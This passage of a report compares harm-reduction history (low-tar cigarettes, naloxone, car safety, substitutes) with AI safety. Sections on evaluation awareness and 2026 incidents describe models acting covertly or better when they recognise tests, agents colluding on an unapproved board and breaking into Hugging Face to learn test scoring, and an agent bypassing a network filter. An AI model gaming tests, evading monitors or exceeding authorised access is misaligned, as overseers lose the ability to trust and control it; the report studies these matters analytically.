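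The study recorded what people smoked only once, at the start, and the smokers of very low-tar cigarettes had used their current brand for an average of four or five years. It therefore can't show what would happen to someone who smoked only low-tar cigarettes from their teens. A follow-up of some participants found that low-tar smokers were more likely to quit later. This difference in quitting would have made low-tar brands look safer than they were, so it can't explain the lack of a benefit.

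Smokers of unfiltered cigarettes had the highest risk, which suggests that filters may have reduced the risk somewhat. People who stuck with unfiltered cigarettes may also have differed from other smokers in ways the researchers did not measure. Either way, the evidence against low-tar brands is stronger than the evidence against filters in general.

Some studies do link lower tar to less cancer. *Systematic review with meta-analysis of the epidemiological evidence in the 1900s* pooled 14 estimates and found a risk 42% higher in the highest tar group than in the lowest. But Harris and colleagues warn that comparing only the extremes can hide where the difference lies. If the highest tar group includes many unfiltered cigarettes, the pooled figure could reflect a benefit from adding a filter and none from lowering tar further.

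*Declining lung cancer mortality of young Australian women despite increased smoking* is harder to dismiss because it links lower tar to falling death rates in a group that was smoking more. But it compares whole populations, so it can't show that the women who smoked low-tar brands were the ones who benefited, and it includes few deaths among the youngest women. Monograph 13 reviewed several kinds of evidence and concluded that the disease risks of smoking had not fallen over 50 years, even though tar readings had dropped by more than 60%.

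### Hazards the tar reading missed

A change that improves one measurement can introduce a danger that nobody is measuring. From 1952 to 1956, Lorillard sold Kent cigarettes with filters containing crocidolite, a particularly dangerous form of asbestos, and advertised the filters as protecting health. Longo, Rigler and Slade (1995), in *Crocidolite Asbestos Fibers in Smoke from Original Kent Cigarettes*, tested surviving packs and found asbestos in the smoke.

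*Asbestos-Associated Diseases in a Cohort of Cigarette-Filter Workers* (Talcott and colleagues, 1989) traced 33 men who had worked in 1953 at the factory that made the filter material. By the time of the study, 28 had died, compared with about eight expected deaths, and asbestos diseases accounted for much of the excess. A filter can remove tar and still cause asbestos disease, which a tar measurement would not detect.

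Adenocarcinoma, a cancer that usually starts in the outer parts of the lung, became more common among smokers as ventilated filters spread. Song, Benowitz and colleagues reviewed published research and internal tobacco company documents in *Cigarette Filter Ventilation and its Relationship to Increasing Rates of Lung Adenocarcinoma* (2017). They concluded that ventilation had probably contributed to the rise, because it changes how tobacco burns and leads people to inhale more smoke, perhaps deeper into the lungs.

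This judgement was based on many kinds of indirect evidence, and other changes happened while tar was falling. Harris and colleagues note that new methods of curing and blending tobacco increased certain nitrosamines, which also cause cancer. It is therefore hard to say how much of the rise is due to the vents.

### Why health scientists backed lower tar

The case for lower tar was reasonable at the time. In the 1950s, researchers showed that smokers had more lung cancer and that painting tobacco tar on mice gave them tumours. Many smokers quit when they heard this, but most could not or would not. If tar caused cancer and people were going to smoke anyway, less tar should have meant less cancer. Monograph 13 calls this a valid conclusion. The mistake was to assume that a lower reading on the machine meant that smokers took in less tar.

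Kozlowski and Abrams (2016), in *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health*, describe how widely health authorities shared the hope that cigarettes could be made less dangerous. The National Cancer Institute worked with cigarette companies on less hazardous products, and a leading cancer researcher told *Life* magazine that the technology that put a man on the moon could produce a safer cigarette. Low-tar brands benefited the companies commercially and politically, but scientists who wanted nothing from the companies also supported these brands.

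Early results were encouraging. *The Epidermis and the Respiratory Tract as Bioassay Systems in Tobacco Carcinogenesis* (1970) reported that people who smoked filtered or low-tar cigarettes had to smoke more of them to develop lung cancer. It predicted that smokers of its day would have a lower risk than those of 1950 unless they smoked more cigarettes. The prediction allowed for smokers compensating with more cigarettes, but not with larger puffs or by covering the vents.

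Adjusting for the number of cigarettes smoked could make low-tar brands look safer than they were. Suppose a man switches from 20 regular cigarettes a day to 30 light ones and inhales as much smoke in total as before. A study that makes this adjustment will compare him with people who smoke 30 regular cigarettes a day. His risk will be lower than theirs, so light cigarettes will look safer. Harris and colleagues checked for this by repeating their analysis without the adjustment, and the results hardly changed.

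Time was the other obstacle, because lung cancer usually follows decades of smoking and low-tar brands did not exceed a tenth of the American market until the mid-1970s. Most early studies therefore compared unfiltered cigarettes with medium-tar filtered ones. If adding a filter did help, those studies would have found a real benefit, and people could easily have assumed that it would continue as tar fell further.

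Warnings about low-tar cigarettes came decades before Monograph 13 was published in 2001. Philip Morris's own researchers discussed compensation in 1961, and by the early 1980s several independent groups had found it in smokers. Hopkin and Evans (1984), in *Cellular effects of smoke from "safer" cigarettes*, exposed human blood cells to equal weights of tar from different brands, and low-tar cigarettes did about as much damage as high-tar ones. A smoker who inhaled as much tar as before could therefore expect about the same harm. Even so, Hopkin and Evans thought low-tar cigarettes had made "some useful contribution". The FTC stopped running the tests itself in 1987, but companies continued to sell brands as "light".

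### How much proof a safety claim needs

Also in 2001, the Institute of Medicine argued that wrongly accepting a product is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because a failed harm reduction policy can do lasting damage across a population and, with tobacco, it would take decades to be sure of the effects. It therefore suggested a higher standard of proof, with governments moving one step at a time and monitoring the results closely. It also thought the industry's history of suppressing evidence was a reason to demand stronger evidence for its claims.

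The Institute gave no formula, but such a rule implies one. Let *B* be the benefit of accepting a true claim, *C* the harm from accepting a false one, and *p* the probability that the claim is true. Accepting the claim does more good than harm on average only if *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*). If the benefit and harm are equal, the claim must be more than 50% likely to be true. If the harm is four times the benefit, it must be more than 80% likely.

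A strict standard rejects some products that would have saved lives. Kozlowski and Abrams argue that American tobacco policy overcorrected in response to the low-tar disaster, until official messages treated all tobacco products as about equally bad. They think this obscured large differences between cigarettes and products that people don't burn.

Regulators can avoid part of this harm by judging a safety measure separately from the claims made about it. A cigarette company could have kept its filters without calling the cigarettes light. Similarly, an AI developer can use a training method that seems to make its models safer without treating a good test result as proof that they are safe. The burden of proof matters most when someone wants to use the result to justify a further step, such as releasing a more capable model.

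### Safety benchmarks that tracked general ability

AI developers measure safety partly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability. For each of dozens of models, they combined scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked how closely the safety scores correlated with it.

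The correlation was high for many benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. A model that knows more tends to avoid these misconceptions, so a developer could improve its model's score just by making the model more capable, and present this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, which means presenting work as improving safety when it does so much less than claimed, or not at all.

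A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer myths is better in that respect, whatever the reason. But if alignment pessimists are right that danger grows with capability, scores on such a benchmark could improve while the danger increases. On some benchmarks in the study, including one that measures knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did score worse.

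That study is now two years old, and researchers have since tried to build tests that separate the two. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) first asked a model a neutral question to find out what it believed, then pressured it to say something else. More capable models had more accurate beliefs but were not reliably more honest about them. MASK therefore measures something TruthfulQA missed. But like any test, it is informative only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

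### AI models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to tell that it is being tested, and it matters for safety if the model then behaves differently. A model could behave well in a test and worse in ordinary use, much as a cigarette with vent holes could produce little tar in the machine and much more in a person's mouth, though this comparison is an inference.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of this, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to consider a set of rules against deception before it acted, then counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a task, in 26 kinds of test that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

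The researchers also read the reasoning the model wrote as it worked, in which it often noted that the task was probably a test. They found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that unawareness increased them. They therefore could not rule out that recognising the tests accounted for part of the improvement.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the trained model recognises 80% of the tests and never acts covertly in those, but acts covertly in 2% of the rest. Its overall rate in testing would be 0.4%. If nothing in ordinary use looks like a test, its rate there would be 2%, five times as high. That would still be a large improvement on 13%, and a much bigger one than low-tar cigarettes achieved. But someone deciding whether to release the model would need to know whether the rate in ordinary use was 0.4% or 2%.

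In its 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described suppressing the internal activity that seemed to go with the model recognising that it was being tested. Some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common, which suggests that this recognition had been improving its test results.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of method can recover a model's ordinary behaviour. They trained a model to use a harmless coding habit only when it classified its situation as a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it acted as it would in normal use. This is encouraging, but the researchers had trained the difference into the model and knew what to look for. A model that developed such a difference during ordinary training might be harder to correct.

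Written reasoning may also become less useful. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its GPT-6 Astra model had reduced monitorability, meaning that people are less able to detect what the model is doing, for example by reading its reasoning. The 2025 study relied on o3's written reasoning to discover that the model recognised its tests. If a later model's reasoning reveals less, researchers who find a low rate of bad behaviour will have less evidence about why it is low.

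### Nicotine and training pressure

Because smokers are addicted, they compensate for a cigarette that delivers less nicotine by smoking it harder to get their usual dose. Nothing comparable pushes an AI model to make up for misbehaviour that training has removed. Its behaviour depends on what training rewarded. If training rewards good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests, the model may learn to behave well only in those situations, or it may learn to behave well in general. Evaluation awareness is therefore a reason to doubt a good test result, but it is weaker evidence of failure than compensation was for cigarettes.

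Developers can also discover many failures much sooner than lung cancer, which took decades to appear. A model that deletes files or deceives customers may be caught within days or months. In July 2026, for instance, the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came to light within the month. Developers can retrain a model, test it again, and monitor how it behaves in real use. That monitoring is the closest AI equivalent of the blood tests that showed how much nicotine smokers were actually absorbing.

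AI testing is harder in other ways, though. Once researchers understood vent holes, they could block them in the machine, and a cigarette already on sale could not respond to the new test. A more capable model may recognise even a more realistic test. Quick feedback also helps only with failures that are frequent enough to notice and mild enough to survive. Alignment pessimists worry most about a model that behaves well until it has the chance to do something irreversible, and months of good behaviour in ordinary use would be weak evidence that a model is not like this.

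## Whether people take more risk once an activity is safer

Smokers of low-tar cigarettes drew harder because they wanted their usual dose of nicotine. People may also change their behaviour because an activity has become safer, or seems to have. For example, a driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely. This is called risk compensation, and critics raise it against almost every kind of harm reduction.

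The larger a safety gain is, the more use must rise to cancel it. If harm per use falls by a share *r*, each use does 1 − *r* times as much harm as before, so total harm returns to its old level when use reaches 1/(1 − *r*) times its old level.

| Fall in harm per use | Use that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times the old level |
| 30% | 1.43 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
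| 99% | 100 times |

Lynn Kozlowski and his colleagues called this balance the risk/use equilibrium. A figure in *Ethical considerations of e-cigarette use for tobacco harm reduction* illustrates it with a product that kills all 100 of its users. A product 90% less dangerous would kill as many people if it had 1,000 users.

The rule is most useful when the activity can't grow much. If a quarter of adults already smoke, the number of smokers can at most quadruple, so new smokers alone couldn't cancel out a fall of more than 75% in harm per smoker. AI development has no such limit, because companies can keep adding chips and staff.

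### Drivers in safer cars

The best-known argument for strong risk compensation is in Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975). Peltzman, an economist, reasoned that if a crash does a driver less harm, the driver has less reason to avoid one. He found signs that American drivers had taken more risks since the government began regulating car safety, and concluded that extra deaths among pedestrians and others outside the cars had offset the lives saved inside them.

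Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had used misleading totals and proxy measures. When Robertson accounted for the different involvement of cars and motorcycles and removed the measures he thought distorted the model, regulation appeared to have reduced deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensating risk-taking, but the engineering gains were much larger.

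The Institute of Medicine judged in 2001 that later research had refuted Peltzman's claim that riskier driving completely offsets the benefit of safety devices. One study it cites found that air bags cut road deaths by between 13.8% and 26.1%. Deaths inside the cars fell, but deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose. Peltzman therefore seems to have been right that drivers compensate, though they do so less than he claimed. He was also right that this can harm other people.

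Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, compared many safety measures using one formula:

Actual safety gain = (1 + *f*) × gain expected if nobody changes behaviour

If *f* is 0, people don't respond. If it is −1, their response cancels the whole gain, and below −1 the measure backfires.

In one experiment, drivers at a junction chose the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. A car with faster acceleration would have given them an extra half second of safety, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three-quarters of the gain. In Munich, researchers compared taxi drivers who had been randomly assigned cars with or without anti-lock brakes. The brakes made no difference to the total number of crashes, although the crashes they seemed to cause were milder than the ones they prevented.

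In a five-year study, cars hit pedestrians about twice as often at painted crossings as at unmarked ones, relative to the number of people crossing. Evans suspected that the paint made pedestrians feel safe without making drivers more careful.

Seat belts, by contrast, produced almost no compensation. Evans put *f* for compulsory belts between −0.1 and 0.2, so the gain was close to what engineers expected or a little larger. He also found no measurable response to any safety change that road users couldn't see, such as reinforcing beams inside car doors.

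His explanation was that drivers respond to what they notice in ordinary driving. They notice better brakes every day, but a seat belt matters only in a crash, which seems remote. A likely $20 fine slows them more than a tiny chance of death does.

Some psychologists have claimed that drivers aim for a fixed level of risk, so no engineering improvement can make them safer for long. Evans thought the data plainly refuted this theory, known as risk homeostasis. The American death rate per mile travelled fell by more than 90% between 1921 and 1988.

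### Naloxone and overdoses

Naloxone can reverse an opioid overdose if someone gives it quickly. By mid-2017 every US state had made it easier to obtain. If people use more opioids, or stronger ones, because they have naloxone nearby, the additional deaths will offset some of the lives it saves.

Doleac and Mukherjee (2018), in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, tested whether wider access to naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, leads people to take more risk. They compared American cities as their states widened access at different times. Opioid-related emergency room visits rose by 15% and opioid-related theft by 30%. Opioid-related deaths did not change on average, but they rose by 14% in the Midwest.

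Hospital visits could rise even if everyone behaved as before, because someone saved by naloxone on Monday may overdose again on Friday, and both overdoses may lead to a visit. Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledged that they could not separate this effect from risk compensation.

The lack of any fall in deaths is harder to explain in this way. But Doleac and Mukherjee had no local figures for how much naloxone people received. They relied partly on Google searches for the drug, which rose by only 7% after the laws changed. If people received little extra naloxone at first, deaths would be unlikely to fall much. Another study, using yearly data for whole states, found that the laws reduced deaths substantially. Doleac and Mukherjee considered their monthly local data more precise.

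Health Affairs' *Does Naloxone Availability Increase Opioid Abuse?* (2018) criticised the study for using weak measurements, not ruling out other possible causes and failing to capture what was driving naloxone use. A commentary on the blog Notes on Liberty says critics also objected that the study gave the laws too little time to work. The commentary adds that more emergency visits could be good news if people who would once have overdosed without medical help were now getting it.

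Doleac and Mukherjee softened their conclusion in the published version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022). They still found no measurable fall in deaths, but wrote that naloxone has a clear role in harm reduction and may need to be combined with other measures. In the earlier version, places with more drug treatment had better results.

Studies that follow individual drug users have found less evidence that they take more risk when drug use becomes safer. *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* (Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues, 2023) compared interviews with 189 people in and around Melbourne before and after they learned to use naloxone and received a supply. After adjustment for factors such as housing and recent treatment, they injected 0.91 times as often as before, with a 95% confidence interval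 from 0.69 to 1.20.

The study was small, and the interval includes a 20% rise in injecting. But by the break-even rule, a rise that large would cancel the benefit only if naloxone cut the risk of death per injection by less than 17%. The study did not measure whether people switched to fentanyl, so it can't rule out that they compensated by using stronger drugs.

A plausible reason for the weak response is that naloxone is unpleasant to rely on. *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits* notes that it causes withdrawal, which opioid users very much want to avoid.

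Compensation is sometimes stronger than this. Doleac and Mukherjee cite research finding that HIV treatment more than doubled patients' number of sexual partners and contributed to a large rise in new infections. Robert MacCoun, the drug policy researcher who helped devise the total-harm formula, concludes from evidence across fields that compensation usually reduces the gains from safety measures without erasing them. The studies of drivers and naloxone mostly fit that conclusion, but they also show that the size of the response varies widely by measure.

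### The dispute over human feedback training

AI developers know about nearly every safety measure in their own models, whereas a driver may never know about the beams in the car doors. This knowledge makes compensation more likely. Many of these measures also resemble better brakes, because they give the developer more control over a product and so make it more useful.

The main disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. In a 2023 defence of his work on it, Paul Christiano argued that it was the simplest plausible way to train a model towards goals that people can recognise but can't write down. He added that researchers needed to try it to learn where it failed, and that more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems help people judge other systems' answers, could build on it.

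Christiano thought the research had sped up AI only slightly. He also argued that holding back such methods would create an overhang, in which models had abilities that people had not yet learned to bring out. Progress would look slower for a while, then become more abrupt when someone learned to use those abilities. But he did not think every improvement in human feedback training counted as progress on alignment.

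Critics answer that governments could have used the slower years to write laws, and researchers could have used them to work on alignment before so much money was at stake.

Later research has mostly addressed how much safety the technique provides. In 2023 Stephen Casper and colleagues surveyed its weaknesses in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People who rate answers make mistakes and can miss subtle faults, so training may reward answers that only look good. Casper and colleagues concluded that developers could fix some of these problems by improving the technique but would need other methods for the rest.

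The break-even rule helps explain why the dispute has lasted. Human feedback training may have substantially cut the harm per use for everyday harms, such as insults or dangerous instructions. For the loss of control that alignment pessimists fear, nobody has measured a reduction. AI development would have to grow by 43% to cancel a 30% reduction, but only by about 5% to cancel a 5% reduction. Pessimists who think the technique barely reduces catastrophic risk can therefore reasonably count it as a net loss, even if they accept Christiano's view that it sped AI up only slightly.

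### Cheaper safety in a race

Robert Trager, a political scientist, and his co-authors have studied this problem with formal models of technology races in which competitors have to trade safety against performance. When safety takes fewer resources, competitors can use the freed resources to go faster, and the total danger may rise.

A much simpler model, invented for this report, shows how this can happen. A single developer chooses a speed *s* between 0 and 1. It earns *s* − *s*²/2, so each increase in speed brings in less than the one before. It also expects to lose *d* × *s* through accidents, where *d* is the danger per unit of speed. Its profit is highest when *s* = 1 − *d*, which makes the total danger *d* × (1 − *d*).

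| Danger per unit of speed | Speed the developer chooses | Total danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

After the first halving of danger, the developer triples its speed, so total danger rises by half. The second halving brings total danger back to where it started. The third brings it below that level, because by then the developer is close to full speed and can't accelerate much more.

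The result depends on the choice of formula, so the numbers have no meaning on their own. But the model gives a reason to ask what limits a developer's speed. If the limit is a shortage of chips or electricity, making AI safer should reduce the total danger, since the developer can't go much faster anyway. If it is fear of accidents, safety work may remove the main restraint. Competition makes the second case worse, because a slow developer may lose customers to a rival, and a rival that stayed out while the technology looked too dangerous may enter the market.

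Developers' safety policies can also build in risk compensation. They often allow a dangerous model's release only with adequate safeguards, so better safeguards lead to release. This rule is sensible if the safeguards work as well as the developer believes, but if they don't, it increases danger by allowing the release of a model that would otherwise have been withheld.

### The climb to Armageddon

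Risk compensation requires someone to change their behaviour. In *AI Safety*, which compares AI development to a climb, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that safety measures can do harm even when nobody's behaviour changes. In their main example, a climber who is bound to fall is four feet up when she asks for chalk to improve her grip. She would break a few bones if she fell now, but the chalk may let her climb high enough for the fall to kill her.

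The argument for AI has four premises:

1. A serious AI failure will happen. The philosophers mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that AI can be expected to reach before it first fails.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make the world worse.

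This argument for withholding safety measures does not apply to safety in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not let them become more dangerous over time.

Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to stay ahead of danger. The philosophers reply that making disasters rarer isn't enough, because the next one then comes later and is therefore worse. Safety would have to improve faster than danger grows, and they give three reasons to doubt that it can. Every safeguard depends on fallible people, rules and switches. Near-perfect safety takes precision, like hitting the centre of a dartboard, but causing damage doesn't. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, a single moment when danger got ahead could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

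These are reasons for doubt, but they don't show that failure is certain. Commercial flying became much safer as aircraft grew larger, even though its safety also depended on fallible people. A pessimist can reply that people in aviation could learn from many crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people.

People who favour mitigation accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. This challenges the second premise. The philosophers accept ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral drug, but they think that undoing the damage from a powerful AI would be harder than preventing it. Mitigation could also delay failure or make its timing less predictable. Suppose damage equals the square of the number of years before failure. A certain failure in year five does 25 units of damage. An even chance of failure in year one or year nine also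 averages year five, but the expected damage is 41 units.

They concede that fixing handholds to the rock could be a good idea even though the climber gets higher, because she can also grab them as she falls. The equivalent in AI would be a measure that both prevents failures and makes the remaining ones less severe.

Holists object to judging a safety measure by the first failure alone. In one example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it is obviously the right thing to do. Similarly, someone who considers an AI catastrophe inevitable may still want to prevent smaller disasters before it.

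The philosophers answer that nobody can be sure the catastrophe is inevitable, and that losing the village might lead people to protect the town. Even if the catastrophe were certain, preventing small disasters could make it come sooner, because AI that seems safe attracts funding. Other holists think AI's benefits could outweigh the eventual catastrophe. The philosophers consider this a very speculative bet.

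The holists' other main reply is that people learn from failure, and learn more from a serious failure than from a mild one. The philosophers respond that if safety makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse too. They concede that they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a high fall would end climbing forever while a low one would not. This matters for AI because a small failure can protect people from a larger one only if it stops development or changes how people continue it.

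### An early failure that ends the project

In another example with invented numbers, an early failure does 1 unit of harm and ends the project. If there is no early failure, development continues, and a late failure does 100 units of harm.

| Safety measure | Chance of early failure | Chance of late failure, if reached | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0.5 + 25 = 25.5 |
| Reduces early failures only | 10% | 50% | 0.1 + 45 = 45.1 |
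| Reduces both | 10% | 20% | 0.1 + 18 = 18.1 |

Reducing only early failures makes things much worse, because more projects survive long enough to fail badly. Once the chance of an early failure is down to 10%, the chance of a late one must fall below about 28% for the measure to help overall.

If early failures never end the project, the measure lowers expected damage slightly, from 50.5 to 50.1, by preventing them. If even one early failure in 20 ended the project, the measure would instead raise expected damage from 49.25 to 49.85. The break-even point is as low as one in 50 because a late failure does so much more damage than an early one.

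### The Hugging Face break-in and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates frontier models, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and about 700 joined the attack. They appeared to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

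According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The attack killed nobody, so it fell far short of a failure by the philosophers' definition. It is more like the low-harm early failure in the worked example, so it offers a rough test of whether such failures stop development.

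Axios reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, as AFP reported that month in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*.

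On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, according to Reuters's *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*.

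OpenAI paused again after one of its agents got past a network filter during training on 20 September and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that month, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, that OpenAI would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

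So far, early failures have delayed projects and stopped one planned release, but they have not ended frontier development at either company. This counts against the strongest version of the argument, in which people can rely on a small disaster to prevent a large one. It doesn't refute the weaker version, because a few incidents can't show that the chance of stopping is below one in 50. Several small failures together might also stop development even if one could not, and the September pause was broader than the August one.

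Early failures may also help by making later ones less likely. Suppose that in the worked example no early failure ends the project, but each one leads to repairs that cut the chance of a late failure from 50% to 45%. Expected damage is then 49.6 with the measure that prevents early failures and 48 without it, because the measure removes a warning that would have led to repairs.

That is a stronger argument for keeping warnings than against safety work. If OpenAI had stopped its agents from leaving the test environment and published a record of what they tried, other developers could have learned much of the same lesson without a break-in at Hugging Face. A near miss might have attracted less attention, though. The break-in led to outside investigations, and calls for a coordinated slowdown followed within two months.

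The pauses also show how safety work can speed up development. If a company stops because it can't contain its agents, better containment lets it resume sooner. An alignment pessimist who helps build that containment should ask whether it would also work on a much more capable model. If it would only prevent another embarrassing break-in, it resembles the measure that cut early failures to 10% but left the late danger unchanged.

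### Counting on other people's safety work

A company may also take more risks because it expects someone else to provide the safety, as one reader of the Philadelphia needle exchange post suspected. Research on cars suggests that risk-taking depends partly on who bears the cost of an accident. Doleac and Mukherjee cite one study that found seat belts had only a small effect on risk-taking, and another that found car insurance caused a large increase in traffic deaths. A driver wearing a seat belt still faces the other costs of a crash, many of which insurance passes to someone else.

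The simple race model gives a similar result. The developer chose a speed of 0.2 when the danger was 0.8 per unit of speed. If other people bear half the losses, it will act as though the danger were 0.4 and choose a speed of 0.6. The real danger per unit of speed is still 0.8, so total danger triples from 0.16 to 0.48.

Free safety work can have a related effect by replacing work that a developer would have paid for. Suppose a developer plans to employ 100 safety researchers, and outsiders then offer to do the work of 20 of them. If the developer moves those 20 to making models more capable, the amount of safety work stays the same and development speeds up.

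How likely outside safety work is to replace a company's own depends on the kind of work. A company has good reason to stop its own chatbot from insulting customers, so outsiders who do this for free mostly save it money. It has less reason to fund basic theory that would help its competitors equally, or an independent investigation that might embarrass it. Outsiders who do these are more likely to add to the total amount of safety work, although basic theory can also make models more capable.

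The objection also assumes that developers would slow down if outside researchers stopped helping them. The events of 2026 are only weak evidence for this. OpenAI and Anthropic paused after failures in their own systems, so they respond to danger they can see, but neither pause shows what they would do if outside researchers withdrew. A developer that fears a visible accident might slow down without that help, but it would have much less reason to slow down over a danger it doesn't believe in. Alignment pessimists think developers underestimate the danger that matters most.

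## Less harmful substitutes: who switches and who starts

Harm reduction can make an existing product safer, as better brakes do for a car, or replace it with a less harmful one. Methadone can replace heroin, and e-cigarettes, which heat a nicotine liquid instead of burning tobacco, can replace cigarettes. Total harm falls if people who use the worse product switch to the better one. It may rise if people who would have quit switch instead, as some smokers did with low-tar brands, or if people who used neither product start using the substitute.

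We can calculate the combined effect of these groups in a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 200 of whom smoke. If shops sell no substitute, 50 of the smokers quit and 150 carry on, each suffering 1 unit of harm. Then shops begin to sell a substitute that does a fifth as much harm as smoking.

| Group | People | Harm without the product | Harm with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke either way | 90 | 90 | 90 |
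| Switch, but would have kept smoking | 60 | 60 | 12 |
| Switch, but would have quit | 30 | 0 | 6 |
| Start, but would have used nothing | 80 | 0 | 16 |
| Total harm | | 150 | 124 |

Harm falls by 17%, even though only 60 of the product's 170 users are better off. If the product did half as much harm as smoking, total harm would rise to 175, although those 60 people would still benefit from switching. The break-even point is about 35% of the harm of smoking (60 ÷ 170).

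Some of the 80 starters might also move on to cigarettes, which critics call a gateway effect. With the original product, 33 of them would have to do so before the town was worse off.

### Enjoyableness, addictiveness and substitutability

The town's numbers assume how many people switch and start. Cawley and Dragone (2023), two economists, built a model to predict this in *Harm Reduction: When Does It Improve Health, and When Does It Backfire?* Three properties of the substitute decide the outcome:

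- Enjoyableness is the pleasure a new user gets from it. If this is too low to justify the price and the future harm, few people will use it and little will change.
- Addictiveness is how much past use increases the desire for more.
- Substitutability is how far using one product reduces the desire for the other.

The last two pull against each other. A smoker who vapes has less need of a cigarette at that moment, but the nicotine also maintains an addiction that makes cigarettes attractive. For people who already use the original product, the model's long-run results come down to two equations, in which *a* and *b* are positive numbers:

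Change in use of the original product = *a* × (addictiveness − upper threshold) × use of the substitute

Change in health harm = *b* × (addictiveness − lower threshold) × use of the substitute

Both thresholds are higher when the products are closer substitutes, so a close substitute can be fairly addictive and still do good.

| Addictiveness of the substitute | Smokers who use it | Non-smokers who use it |
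|---|---|---|
| Below both thresholds | Smoke less, and their health improves | Use only the substitute, and their health worsens |
| Between the thresholds | Smoke less, but their health worsens | Use only the substitute, and their health worsens |
| Above both thresholds | Smoke more, and their health worsens | Take up both products, and their health worsens |

In the middle case, a smoker may give up cigarettes and still end up less healthy because they use the substitute heavily. In some of the model's simulations, smoking rises just after the substitute arrives and later falls to zero, so an early evaluation could lead people to reject a policy that would have worked.

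Cawley and Dragone cite several studies in which smoking increased when vaping became more expensive. They infer that vaping is not addictive enough to fall in the worst case. It could still fall in the middle case, where a tax on vaping would increase smoking but also improve health. The model also assumes that people weigh the future consequences of addiction before they start, which many 14-year-olds probably don't do.

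Methadone is arguably the best example of a less harmful substitute. It acts on the same brain receptors as heroin, but more slowly and with less of a high. People swallow it, so they don't need a needle. Buprenorphine, a related medicine, activates those receptors only partly, which makes an overdose less likely. The hepatitis C studies suggest that treatment with these medicines also prevents infections.

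The United States has nevertheless made both hard to get. American patients generally have to take methadone at a clinic while staff watch, whereas doctors in Britain, Canada and Australia have been able to prescribe it for use at home since the 1960s. Until 2023, American doctors also needed eight hours of training and a federal waiver to prescribe buprenorphine, although they faced lighter rules for the opioid painkillers that had helped cause the overdose epidemic.

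### What e-cigarettes do for smokers

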